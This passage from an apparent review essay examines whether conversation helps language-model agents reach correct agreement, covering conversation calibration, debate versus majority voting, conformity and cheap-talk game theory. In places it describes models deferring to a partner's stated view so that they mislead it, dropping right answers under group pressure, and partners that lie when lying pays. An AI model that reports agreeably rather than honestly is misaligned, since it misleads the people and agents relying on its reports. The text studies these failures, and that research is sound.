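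### Calibration in place of perfect rationality

No language model is a perfect Bayesian, so it helps to know how much of the theory holds without perfect rationality. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces that assumption with a condition on track records. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new case each day. The model was trained on data from more patients, but the doctor can see how the current patient reacts to touch. After each discussion, both learn the outcome.

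A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives probability 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. Conversation calibration asks for more. The forecasts must remain right on average when one looks only at the days on which the partner had just stated a particular number. Write $p_k$ for the probability stated in round $k$, $p_{k-1}$ for the partner's statement just before it, and $y = 1$ if the event happens. Then in every round after the first,

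$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p_k,\, p_{k-1}) = p_k.$$

Suppose the model predicts a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 days, and the event happens on 70 of them, so the model is calibrated. But suppose the doctor had just predicted 0.4 on 50 of those days, and the event happened on 25 of them, while on the other 50 the doctor had predicted 0.9, and it happened on 45. The model should have predicted 0.5 on the first group of days and 0.9 on the second. It did not use the information in the doctor's forecasts, so it was not conversation-calibrated.

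If both parties are conversation-calibrated, then over a long enough run of days their forecasts come within $\varepsilon$ of each other after at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds on all but a fraction $\delta$ of days. This matches Aaronson's bound without requiring a common prior or Bayesian reasoning. His argument still works because a conversation-calibrated reply has a lower average squared error than the statement before it, by the average squared gap between the two. Longer conversations therefore end in more accurate forecasts.

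Bayesians with a correct prior are automatically conversation-calibrated. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to make any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whoever its partner is. In a larger group, one central member has to be conversation-calibrated with everyone else, and the others only with that member.

Instead of stating probabilities, the parties can each name the action they think best. If their unstated forecasts stay right on average given the two actions just named, they agree after at most $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, meaning that each considers the other's choice at most $\varepsilon$ worse than its own.

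Calibration does not help Alice and Bob in the coin example. Both say 1/2 every day and the results differ on half the days, so they are perfectly calibrated. But the theorem guarantees improvement only in proportion to the length of the conversation, and theirs ends immediately.

### When naming an action is not enough

Agents can often agree on what to do for different reasons, and Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, have an example of how much this can hide. Three fair bits $b_1, b_2, b_3$ each equal $+1$ or $-1$. Alice sees $b_1$ and $b_3$, and Bob sees $b_2$. Both know that the probability that "yes" is the right decision is

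$$p^* = \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

Let the bits be $+1, -1, +1$. Then $p^* = 0.50 + 0.20 - 0.15 - 0.10 = 0.45$, and the right decision is "no".

Suppose Alice and Bob exchange probabilities. Alice doesn't know $b_2$, which appears in both of the later terms, so those terms average out to zero for her and she says 0.70. Bob knows she would have said 0.30 if $b_1$ were $-1$, so he now knows both $b_1$ and $b_2$, and says 0.55. Alice knows he would have said 0.85 if $b_2$ were $+1$, so she now knows all three bits and says 0.45.

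If they exchange only preferred actions, Alice begins with "yes". Bob works out 0.55 and also says "yes". But he would have said "yes" at 0.85 too, so Alice learns nothing about $b_2$. Her estimate stays at 0.70, and repeating their answers would not change it.

| Round | Speaker | Belief when they exchange probabilities | Belief when they exchange actions | Action named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | 0.70 | yes |
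| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | 0.55 | yes |
| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | 0.70 | yes |

The same thing happens whenever $b_2 = -1$ and $b_3 = +1$, which is a quarter of the time. With these weights the loss of accuracy is small, because the probabilities are close to even in the cases that go wrong. Over all combinations of bits, exchanging probabilities leads to the right decision 72.5% of the time and exchanging actions 70%. Alice would also have been right 70% of the time alone, so exchanging actions with Bob did not improve her accuracy.

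The coin puzzle is almost the same problem with the first weight set to zero. Alice would then open by stating 1/2 whatever she had seen, so Bob would have nothing to decode. The weights must also be chosen so that different bits never lead to the same stated probability. For example, if the first two weights were equal, a statement of 0.50 from Bob could come from two different combinations of bits. Sending the whole conversation history with each message would remove this ambiguity.

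Shi and colleagues also trained small transformers on a 30-bit version of the task. Over five rounds, the transformers that exchanged probabilities improved as the theory predicts, while those that exchanged actions stalled. These networks had learned from two million examples of a single task, a very different situation from two commercial agents interacting for the first time.

### Overconfidence and deference

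Alice can decode Bob's 0.55 only if it is what he really believes. Shi and colleagues model two ways in which a language model's report may depart from its belief. The report may exaggerate or understate the model's confidence, and it may lean towards whatever the previous speaker said. If $p_k$ is the belief that the speaker's evidence supports and $p_{k-1}$ is the previous report, the speaker reports

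$$\hat{p}_k = \tfrac{1}{2} + c\left(p_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \lambda\left(p_{k-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

An honest, accurate speaker has $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. The speaker is overconfident if $c$ is above 1 and underconfident if it is below 1. A positive $\lambda$ measures deference, because it pulls the report toward the previous one regardless of the evidence.

Overconfidence alone may be harmless. With $c = 1.4$ and $\lambda = 0$, Bob says 0.57 instead of 0.55. Alice knows that an honest Bob could only have said 0.55 or 0.85, so she picks the nearer value and correctly takes him to mean 0.55.

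Deference does more damage. With $c = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 1$, Bob reports

$$0.50 + 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.74.$$

This is nearer to 0.85, so Alice concludes that $b_2$ is $+1$. She then adds her own third bit and arrives at 0.95 instead of the correct 0.45, so Bob's attempt to be agreeable has left her almost certain of the wrong decision.

If she knew $c$ and $\lambda$, she could undo the distortion:

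$$p_k = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{c}\left[\left(\hat{p}_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \lambda\left(p_{k-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right].$$

Putting in 0.74 and 0.70 gives 0.55 again. In practice, a researcher doesn't need to know $c$ or $\lambda$, and can instead collect past conversations with their outcomes and train a small program to predict the outcome from the last two reports. Shi and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable scoring rule, the program's prediction will equal $p_k$. The program needs both reports because a report of 0.74 implies a different $p_k$ after 0.70 than after 0.30. Without deference, the current report is enough.

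The correction works whenever different beliefs still produce different reports. It fails if $c = 0$, because the speaker then repeats a version of the previous report and adds nothing of its own. It also fails if the speaker gives the same report for different beliefs. Suppose Bob says 0.90 whenever he leans towards "yes". After Alice reports 0.70, Bob's actual belief could be 0.55 or 0.85 with equal probability, so the best correction is the average, 0.70. The corrected number is perfectly calibrated but identical to Alice's report.

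### Which of the assumptions language models meet

The common prior is the hardest assumption to defend. Aaronson discusses an argument by economists that any two people had the same prior before something, such as schooling, made their priors differ, so what look like different priors are just different experiences. This argument does not seem to help with language models, because an untrained network has no opinions that it could have in common with another. Models from different developers have learned from different texts and gone through different post-training, so they might not agree even if they had the same evidence.

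Copies of one model come much closer to having a common prior than different models do, so Aumann's theorem fits two copies reading different documents better than it fits Claude talking to Gemini. The calibration results are more relevant to dialogue between different model families.

The parties also have to know what each other's statements mean. Bob can decode 0.70 only because he knows the weights and which bits Alice can see. Aaronson explicitly makes the general assumption that each agent knows what the other would know in every possible state of the world. A purchasing agent doesn't know this about another company's sales agent. A correction learned from past conversations can partly make up for this, because it shows what a partner's 0.70 has meant on average.

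Researchers can test whether models update as the theory requires. Aaronson imagines a conversation about whether useful quantum computers will exist by 2050. Bob says 5% and Alice says 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, though it may be higher or lower in a particular case. People who are arguing hardly ever expect this. Two conversation-calibrated models would have to meet the same condition, so researchers could collect exchanges in which one model said 90% and check whether the other's replies averaged 90%. The moral debates suggest that many pairs would fail, because the models differed so much in how far they followed a partner's verdict. If stated probabilities vary in the same way, each pair will need its own correction, and a new one whenever a developer updates either model.

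Calibration requires many similar questions with known answers. Deliveries arrive late or on time, so the shop and the courier could build a record. Moral dilemmas and debates about how to align AI have no outcome to check, so these results are of little use for the kind of conversation Cox wants. Two agents meeting for the first time also have no record. Yet correction is needed, because Shi and colleagues found that the raw probabilities language models stated in a maze task were often no more useful than bare actions.

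Finally, the theorems assume honest reports. A partner that always reported $1 - p$ would be no obstacle, because a model could learn to reverse its reports. A partner that is honest until lying benefits it is much harder to handle, because its past reports are a poor guide to when it will lie. The procedure of Collina and colleagues keeps a model's own forecasts calibrated whoever it talks to, but quick agreement depends on both parties being calibrated. These results don't give the partner a reason to be honest, so any incentive for honesty would have to come from outside the conversation.

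## The case that talking adds little to voting

In Aumann's agreement theorem, the parties can learn from each other because each has evidence the other lacks. In most experiments on debate between models, every model receives the same question and no other evidence, so some researchers expect discussion to add little to a vote.

### The standard procedure

Most experiments use a form of multi-agent debate that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each model first gives an answer, and then all the models revise at the same time, each after reading the others' solutions along with its own. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers match, and a program then takes the most common answer.

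The procedure therefore ends in a vote. If five models start with the answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, a vote before the discussion already gives 12. Discussion helps only if it turns wrong group answers into right ones more often than it does the reverse. It does have one advantage in principle, because a vote can only pick an answer that a model has already given. *FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Du and colleagues showed the right answer can emerge in a later round even if no model started with it.

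### Why beliefs may not improve on average

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue mathematically that discussion does not change each model's chance of being right. They treat each model as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a model's urn has 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. Five copies of the model start with identical urns. Each gives an answer, reads all five answers (including its own), and adds a matching ball to its urn for each one.

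On average, 3 of the 5 answers are right, so the expected new probability is

$$\frac{6 + 3}{10 + 5} = 0.6.$$

The same thing happens with any numbers. If the urn has $S$ balls, the probability of the right answer is $p$, and the model reads $N$ answers, then

$$E[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{pS + pN}{S + N} = p.$$

Mathematicians use the term "martingale" for a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A particular debate can still raise or lower the probability of a correct answer. All five copies answer correctly about 8% of the time, and the probability then rises to 11/15, or 0.73. Only one answers correctly about equally often, and the probability then falls to 7/15, or 0.47. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the gains and losses cancel.

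A vote has no such limit. If five copies each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. With 25 copies, that rises to 85%. When there are many options, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer as long as each copy is more likely to choose it than any other option, even if that probability is below one half.

In the urn example, discussion makes the vote slightly worse. After one exchange, a new vote of the five copies is right 67.5% of the time, down from 68.3%. The second vote is right 88% of the time if all five started with the right answer, but only 44% of the time if just one did. Overall, the bad starts lower accuracy more than the good starts raise it.

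### What the urn leaves out

In the urn model, each answer adds one ball, whether it rests on a valid proof or a blunder. A debater that could recognise a good argument would add more balls for the answer backed by the proof, and its chance of being right would rise. The martingale result therefore describes debaters that treat each other's answers as votes. It can't show that real AI models do this, because the urn model leaves out the reasons behind the answers.

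The updating is also odd as Bayesian reasoning, because the copies share the same belief and have read the same question, so another copy's answer gives them no new information. A reasoner who knew this would leave its urn unchanged. By contrast, when Alice told Bob her probability for a late delivery, he could infer something about a table he had not seen. The martingale result has little bearing on a shop's agent and a courier's agent who know different things.

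The proof also requires that the average belief of the models a debater reads equals its own belief. Identical copies that all read each other meet this condition, but different models usually don't. For different models, Choi and colleagues prove the weaker result that the group's average belief is a martingale if all the models read each other and all the urns have the same number of balls. A model with more balls is harder to sway, so this result requires all the models to be equally easy to sway. Real pairs probably don't meet that requirement. In the moral debates that Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran, Claude changed its verdict about nine times as often as GPT did when the two debated each other.

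When two models differ in how readily they change their answers, talking raises their average accuracy only if the better model is the one that changes less. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and model B 50%. Each draws its answer from an urn of balls, then reads both answers, of which 1.4 are right on average, and adds a ball for each. If A starts with 100 balls and B with 10, A falls to 89.6% and B rises to 53.3%, so their average rises from 70% to 71.5%. If A starts with 10 balls and B with 100, the average falls to 68.5%.

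### What happened to accuracy

Choi and colleagues used five copies of one small model to compare debate with voting on seven sets of questions. The questions covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgements about which of two replies is better. The table gives average accuracy when every copy reads all the others' answers.

| Model | One answer | Vote of five | Two rounds of debate, then a vote | Five rounds of debate, then a vote |
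|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting won with less computation, using only the first 5 of the 15 answers that two rounds of debate produce. For Qwen, though, voting's lead comes entirely from 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With arithmetic excluded, Llama's vote still leads debate, 69.7% to 67.2%.

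The martingale claim is about the average accuracy of the individual copies before any final vote. Choi and colleagues describe their measurements of this as essentially flat. But on formal logic, Qwen's average fell every round, from 49.4% in round one to 44.9%, 42.5%, 41.6% and 40.5% in round five. A martingale can drift by luck, but with 126 questions the standard error would be about 4.5 points at most, so a steady 9-point fall looks more like a real loss. Qwen ended lower than it began on six of the seven sets, though by less than a point on three of them.

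The series probably also misses the largest change. Choi and colleagues treat a vote without debate as round zero, so round one should come after the first exchange. Qwen's single answers to the arithmetic questions were right 81% of the time, but the arithmetic series starts at 54%. If the numbering is consistent, reading each other's answers immediately lowered the copies' accuracy by 27 points, and the line looks flat only because it starts after that drop.

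A more direct test supports the martingale better. Choi and colleagues paused debates on formal logic at a given round and ran the next round five times from there. Average accuracy changed by −0.5 to +2.3 points. The copies in this test read only what some of their peers wrote, which may have limited any loss of accuracy.

Part of debate's good reputation may come from scoring errors. A scoring program from earlier work marked some right answers wrong because it failed to find them in the text. With that program, debate beat voting on school mathematics problems by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the models to write their final answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

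### Mixing stronger and weaker models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates between models of very different ability. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave each group two rounds of debate. They drew 100 questions each from CommonsenseQA (common sense), MMLU (school and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The results below show the accuracy of four groups by vote before and after debate, and the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini alone.

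| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| GPT alone | 74.8% | 82.6% | 93.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA and in seven on MMLU, but raised it in six on GSM8K. Many of the changes are smaller than the standard errors, which run from about 1 to 4 points, though the larger ones are hard to attribute to chance. Accuracy in the group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%, so debate must have changed at least 12 in every 100 group answers from right to wrong.

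No group did better after debate than GPT-4o-mini alone on either CommonsenseQA or MMLU. The group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU after debate but still finished 19 points behind GPT-4o-mini. For someone who knows which model is best, the obvious choice on these questions is to ask that model and skip both the debate and the vote.

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers and found that more of them went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This can happen even if models abandon right and wrong answers at the same rate, as long as more answers start out right. Suppose models give 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and the rate is 20%. Debate corrects 8 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 12 of the 60 right ones, so 56 are right at the end.

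In general, if accuracy starts at $a$, debate corrects a fraction $c$ of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction $s$ of the right ones, then the new accuracy is

$$a + c(1-a) - sa,$$

and debate helps only if $c/s > a/(1-a)$. Starting from 60%, models must correct wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they spoil right ones. Starting from 90%, they must do so at more than 9 times the rate. So a surplus of spoiled answers doesn't prove that models prefer bad arguments, but it does show how well strong models have to tell good arguments from bad before talking is worth their while.

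Wynn and colleagues suspect that conformity leads models to give up right answers. A model was most likely to do so when neither of the others agreed with it. Telling the models that each right answer would earn a payoff and that they should maximise the total did not significantly reduce these harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A sensible reasoner would also doubt an answer that both its partners rejected, especially if it had evidence that its own answers were often wrong. A promise of reward won't help a model that already aims for the right answer but can't identify which argument is sound.

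### Shared misconceptions

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, published in 2024, try to explain why a group settles on a common error. They assume that some underlying idea, which they call a latent concept, lies behind every question and every answer. A model infers which idea is in play and answers accordingly. Write $x$ for the question, $\theta$ for an idea and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the messages of the last round. The probability that a model replies with $z$ is then proportional to

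$$\sum_{\theta} P(z \mid \theta)\, P(x \mid \theta)\, P(\theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

Without the product at the end, the expression describes how the model would answer alone. The product accounts for the other messages, each of which multiplies the weight of the ideas it fits.

Suppose a model working alone favours the right idea over a wrong one by 3 to 1. It then reads messages that each fit the wrong idea twice as well as the right one. After one message the odds are 3 to 2, after two they are 3 to 4, and after five they are 3 to 32, so the model gives the right idea less than a 9% chance. If the five messages came from five copies of a model making the same mistake, they should count for little more than one, but the formula multiplies them as though each were independent evidence.

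Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar messages grows, a model's reply comes to depend only on the idea those messages share. They also say a model has a misconception if a particular wrong idea seems to fit better than the right one on more than half of the questions that come from the right idea. The more members of a group share the same misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy after debate. They doubt that adding models would fix this, since different models learn from much the same data.

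To test this pull toward the majority, researchers showed each model eleven answers and controlled how many of them gave a randomly chosen option. The more answers gave that option, the more likely the model was to repeat it. Because the researchers had chosen the option at random, the number of answers in its favour was not evidence of whether it was correct. But the models had no way of knowing that, and in an ordinary debate a large majority is some evidence.

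Hu and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from nearly the same formula. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes their theory, in which discussion amplifies the truth. This requires at least one model to start with a response that fits the right idea better than any other. According to the theory, that response makes the next round more accurate than it would otherwise have been, and under some further conditions debate beats the initial vote.

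The two theories are compatible, because the formula gives more weight to whichever idea the arguments fit better. One argument that fits the right idea eight times as well as the wrong one cancels three arguments that each fit the wrong idea twice as well as the right one. Debate's usefulness therefore depends on whether right answers come with more convincing reasons and whether the models can recognize them. This may explain why Wynn and colleagues found gains on school mathematics, where a reader can check each step, but none on common sense, where there is little to check. It does not explain why arithmetic was the worst subject for debate between Qwen copies.

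### How opinion settles in a network

In the urn model, early answers matter most because five new balls change the mix in an urn of 10 much more than in an urn of 30. If all five copies happen to answer correctly in the first round, their probability of answering correctly rises from 60% to 73%. If it is still 60% after four rounds, five correct answers in the fifth raise it only to 66%. The group's opinion gradually settles, but nothing in the process ensures that it settles on the correct answer.

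Who reads whom also matters. Choi and colleagues give an example with three copies of a model in a line, where the middle copy reads all three and each end copy reads only itself and the middle one. All three start with two balls and a 50% chance of answering correctly, and only the first answers correctly. The first copy then stays at 50%, the middle one drops to 40% and the last drops to 25%. Identical models now disagree just because of their positions in the line, and the martingale result no longer applies to each of them.

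Scores fell more slowly in their experiments when each copy read only some of its peers' answers. Qwen copies connected this way averaged 73.3% after two rounds and 71.6% after five, while fully connected copies fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. The worst arrangement routed everything through one central copy, which combined the answers and wrote the new one, so any mistake it made passed to all the others. This arrangement averaged 65.5% for Qwen after two rounds and 60.9% for Llama, both below a single copy working alone.

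These groups are very small for networks. Choi and colleagues used five copies of a model, and Estornell and Liu's largest debates had twelve models. A market with thousands of purchasing and sales agents might behave differently, particularly if the agents don't all face the same question at once.

### Designs that resist conformity

If conformity is the problem, a designer can change what the models read, what they aim for or when they talk. Choi and colleagues first tried the simpler approach of using the majority vote within the debate. In one version, a model keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the last round. In another, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, both versions averaged about 76% with Qwen, up from 73% for ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

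Another version of the experiment prevented a model from changing its answer once it was right. On formal logic, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%. The method can't be used in practice because it needs an answer key, but the result shows how much a group could gain if its members knew when to keep their answers.

Estornell and Liu change what the models read during debate. They keep the responses that differ most from each other and those that best fit the question, and use a model to list and correct the errors in each. Six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 79% on MMLU with these changes, compared with 74% for ordinary debate and 73% for a single copy. Groups of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 also improved, from 73% to 78%. But some of the changes made results worse when used alone, and the correction step needs extra calls to the models. The main results don't include a vote without debate,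 so it is unclear whether the improved method would beat one.

#### Dropping consensus as the goal

Cui and colleagues think models should not try to agree at all. They tell each model that some of the others may be adversaries, and that it should change its answer only if there is a clear sign that the answer is wrong. They then score the answers from every round instead of only the last. An answer gains points when a model first gives it, keeps it or switches to it, and loses points when a model abandons it. Later rounds count for less because the pressure to conform has had longer to build up.

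The rule treats a changed answer as a sign of progress. Wynn and colleagues found that in ordinary debates, models changed their answers for the worse more often than for the better, so the method depends on the new instructions making models better at judging when to change. Cui and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy on eight sets of questions with only one round of debate. They acknowledge that on easy questions the instructions can make models keep answers they should change, and they offer a second version without those instructions.

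Their own formula for conformity shows why resisting it has a price. Let $P_{\text{in}}(r)$ be the probability that a model would give answer $r$ on its own, and $S(r)$ a score for how well $r$ matches what the others wrote. The model's actual probability of giving $r$ is proportional to

$$P_{\text{in}}(r)\, e^{\beta S(r)},$$

where $\beta$ is positive for a conformist, zero for a model that ignores the others, and negative for a contrarian. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time alone, the others are unanimous, and $S$ is 1 for their answer and 0 for the alternative.

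| | The others are right | The others are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conformist ($\beta = 1$) | 86% | 46% |
| Independent ($\beta = 0$) | 70% | 70% |
| Contrarian ($\beta = -0.5$) | 59% | 79% |

If the others are right 70% of the time, the conformist averages 74% and the contrarian 65%, so a model that can't judge arguments does better by conforming. Telling it to resist will help only if it also reads the arguments more carefully, which would raise $P_{\text{in}}$. Cui and colleagues expect this because the instructions tell each model to look for flaws in the others' reasoning.

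#### Rewarding useful information

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply to the case for voting. They think debate fails because designers give the models the wrong goal. Models that must win an argument mislead the judge, and models that must agree drop objections they should have pressed. In their own design, each model's goal is to supply information the other missed.

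The task is to decide whether a piece of text written by GPT-4 contains a mistake. Two different models first answer alone and debate only if they disagree. Each must support its claims with quotations, which a program checks word for word, point out possible weaknesses in its own case, and state how confident it is. A judge, which runs on the same model as one of the debaters, then decides.

Chen and colleagues measure success with the F2 score, which combines recall (the share of real mistakes found) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and gives recall more weight. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0 and Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 77.3. Together they scored 62.1 when they competed, 82.1 when they sought consensus and 83.5 when they collaborated. When the pair sought consensus, their chance of settling on the right answer depended little on which model had been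 right. This is better evidence of conformity than Wynn and colleagues' tallies, because it shows models giving way regardless of the merits.

The collaborative design also beat a simple vote in all six pairings tested. The F2 score exaggerates this advantage because it penalises false alarms only lightly. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama on mathematics problems, the published scores imply that collaboration caught every mistake but that about 36% of its alarms were false. On the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, collaboration still led in every pairing, by between 1.2 and 7.1 points on average. A vote between two models is a weak baseline because there is no majority when they disagree. But Chen and colleagues also sampled each model repeatedly, and the larger vote's F2 score levelled off at about 82 after 28 calls, below the score for collaboration.

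Discussion can add something to voting, at least when the task is to spot a mistake and one model can quote a line that the other missed. The gain is small and depends on how capable the other model is. When GPT-4o-mini collaborated with the weaker Mistral-Small, the pair scored 79.4, lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B together scored no higher than Qwen alone.

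#### Confidence and leadership

Yoa and colleagues deliberately give the models unequal roles in the debate. One model, the leader, answers first. A program checks how much probability the leader gave to each word or number in its answer, and if the leader was confident, the process stops. If not, another model challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, another model adds a supporting contribution, and the leader may then consult an expert. Only the leader updates, so the martingale proof no longer applies.

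That alone does not make the leader more accurate, since the central copy in Choi and colleagues' experiments also broke the symmetry and did badly. Yoa and colleagues prove that their design gains at least

$$P(\text{unsure}) \times \rho \times \delta$$

over the leader alone. Here $\rho$ is the chance that a model consulted by an unsure leader has a good, correct response, and $\delta$ is how much that response improves the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, $\rho$ is one half and $\delta$ is 20 points, the gain is 3 points. But the proof assumes that when none of the consulted models has such a response, the leader ends up no worse than if it had kept its first answer. This rules out the net damage that Wynn and colleagues observed, so the proof can't show that the design prevents it.

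The argument for consulting other models only when the leader is unsure is still sensible. If a leader is right 95% of the time when confident, a second opinion can correct at most 5% of those answers and could spoil the rest. Yoa and colleagues report accuracy on a par with full debate, using about 1.3 times as many words as a single model. The design would also suit agents from different companies, because it requires a confidence estimate only from the leader.

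### Stronger models

Most of these results come from small or older models. The most capable model in *Debate or Vote* was GPT-4. Three copies of it scored 99.7% on arithmetic by voting and 98.7% after a round of debate. On common-sense questions, they scored 87.2% by voting and 87.9% after debate. Models this capable leave little room for either method to improve scores on these questions.

A newer test suggests that stronger models also change their answers less often. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, members of the groups with GPT-5.6 Terra switched options so rarely that their average accuracy could not have moved by more than about 5 points, even if every switch had been in the same direction. Models that switch this rarely would abandon far fewer right answers than Mistral and Llama did, but they would also correct few wrong ones.

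## The case that talk does not bind parties with different interests

The agreement theorems assume honest reports, and in most of the debate experiments the models shared the goal of finding the right answer. But agents that work for different companies will sometimes gain from a partner's mistake. Game theorists study what such agents can achieve through cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly affect payoffs and bind no one.

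In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out that a message affects payoffs through the listener's response, so a speaker has a reason to tell the truth if a misinformed listener would do something that also hurts the speaker. They therefore reject the view of some economists that nobody should believe talk because lying carries no penalty. They also reject the opposite view among economists, that talk leads people to the best outcome available.

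### When a message is believable

In their main example, a firm must give Sally one of two jobs without knowing whether her ability is high or low. Each cell lists Sally's payoff first and the firm's second.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability, if the demanding job would only stress her | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low ability, if the demanding job pays better | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

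If the demanding job would bring a low-ability Sally nothing but stress, she wants the firm to know her true ability, so the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better, she will claim high ability either way, so her claim carries no information. The firm, which thinks both abilities equally likely, then gives her the undemanding job, because that is worth 1.5 to the firm on average and the demanding job only 0.5. This also hurts a high-ability Sally, who has no way to show that she is telling the truth.

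Most real cases fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker who wants to exaggerate by a limited amount. Suppose the urgency of a delivery is a number $t$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the shop's agent knows it. The courier's agent wants its estimate to equal $t$, while the shop's agent wants that estimate to be $t + b$, where both sides know $b$. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the number it wants.

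The courier's agent can't rely on exact claims about urgency. With $b = 0.1$, a shop with urgency 0.5 would say 0.6, and if the courier's agent learned to subtract 0.1, the shop's agent would say 0.7. Vaguer claims can still be reliable. Suppose the shop's agent says "can wait" when its urgency $t$ is below 0.3 and "urgent" when it is above. The courier's agent then estimates 0.15 after the first message and 0.65 after the second. At $t = 0.3$ the shop's agent would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two. It therefore prefers the lower estimate when $t$ is below 0.3 and the higher one when $t$ is above, so it has no reason to lie.

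With more messages, the range of values that each message covers must be wider than the range below it by $4b$. The ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, so $N$ different messages are possible only if

$$2bN(N-1) < 1.$$

This allows seven messages when $b = 0.01$, three when $b = 0.05$ and two when $b = 0.1$. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, only one message is left, so the shop's agent sends it in every case and the courier's agent learns nothing from it. The ranges widen towards the top, so claims of great urgency are the least precise.

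Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium in their model has this form. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Under further assumptions, they also show that the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they use the equilibrium with the most messages. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

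A party may also prefer to say nothing, even when it has no need to lie. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells the firm, it hires her for that task, and she gets 2 while the firm gets 5. If she keeps quiet, the firm would make only 1.5 on average by guessing, so it hires her as a manager who chooses the task, and both get 3. The proofs about pooling information leave out this kind of reason to keep quiet.

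### Messages that everyone ignores

Even when interests match perfectly, the parties can fail to communicate. Suppose the firm ignores whatever Sally says. Her words then make no difference, so she may say anything, and if what she says is unrelated to her ability, the firm is right to ignore it. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, which *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as one where the sender's strategy doesn't depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's doesn't depend on the signal. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, so rationality alone can't guarantee that anyone will listen.

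Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd in cases like Sally's, where she has no reason to lie. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe what was said. Language models learned from human text, so they probably start from the usual meanings too. Babbling seems a more serious danger when the motive to lie is strong enough to give listeners good reason to ignore the speaker.

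### Promises to cooperate

So far the speaker has been describing a fact. If the speaker instead promises to do something, whether to believe the promise depends on whether the speaker will still want to keep it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore scores higher by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0).

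Suppose Bob promises to cooperate. If Alice believes him, she earns most by defecting, and the same is true for Bob if he believes the same promise from her. Alice also has no reason to believe him, because he would make the same promise if he planned to defect, since her cooperation would then give him 5 instead of 1. Promises alone do not change this, though an enforceable contract or the prospect of meeting again could.

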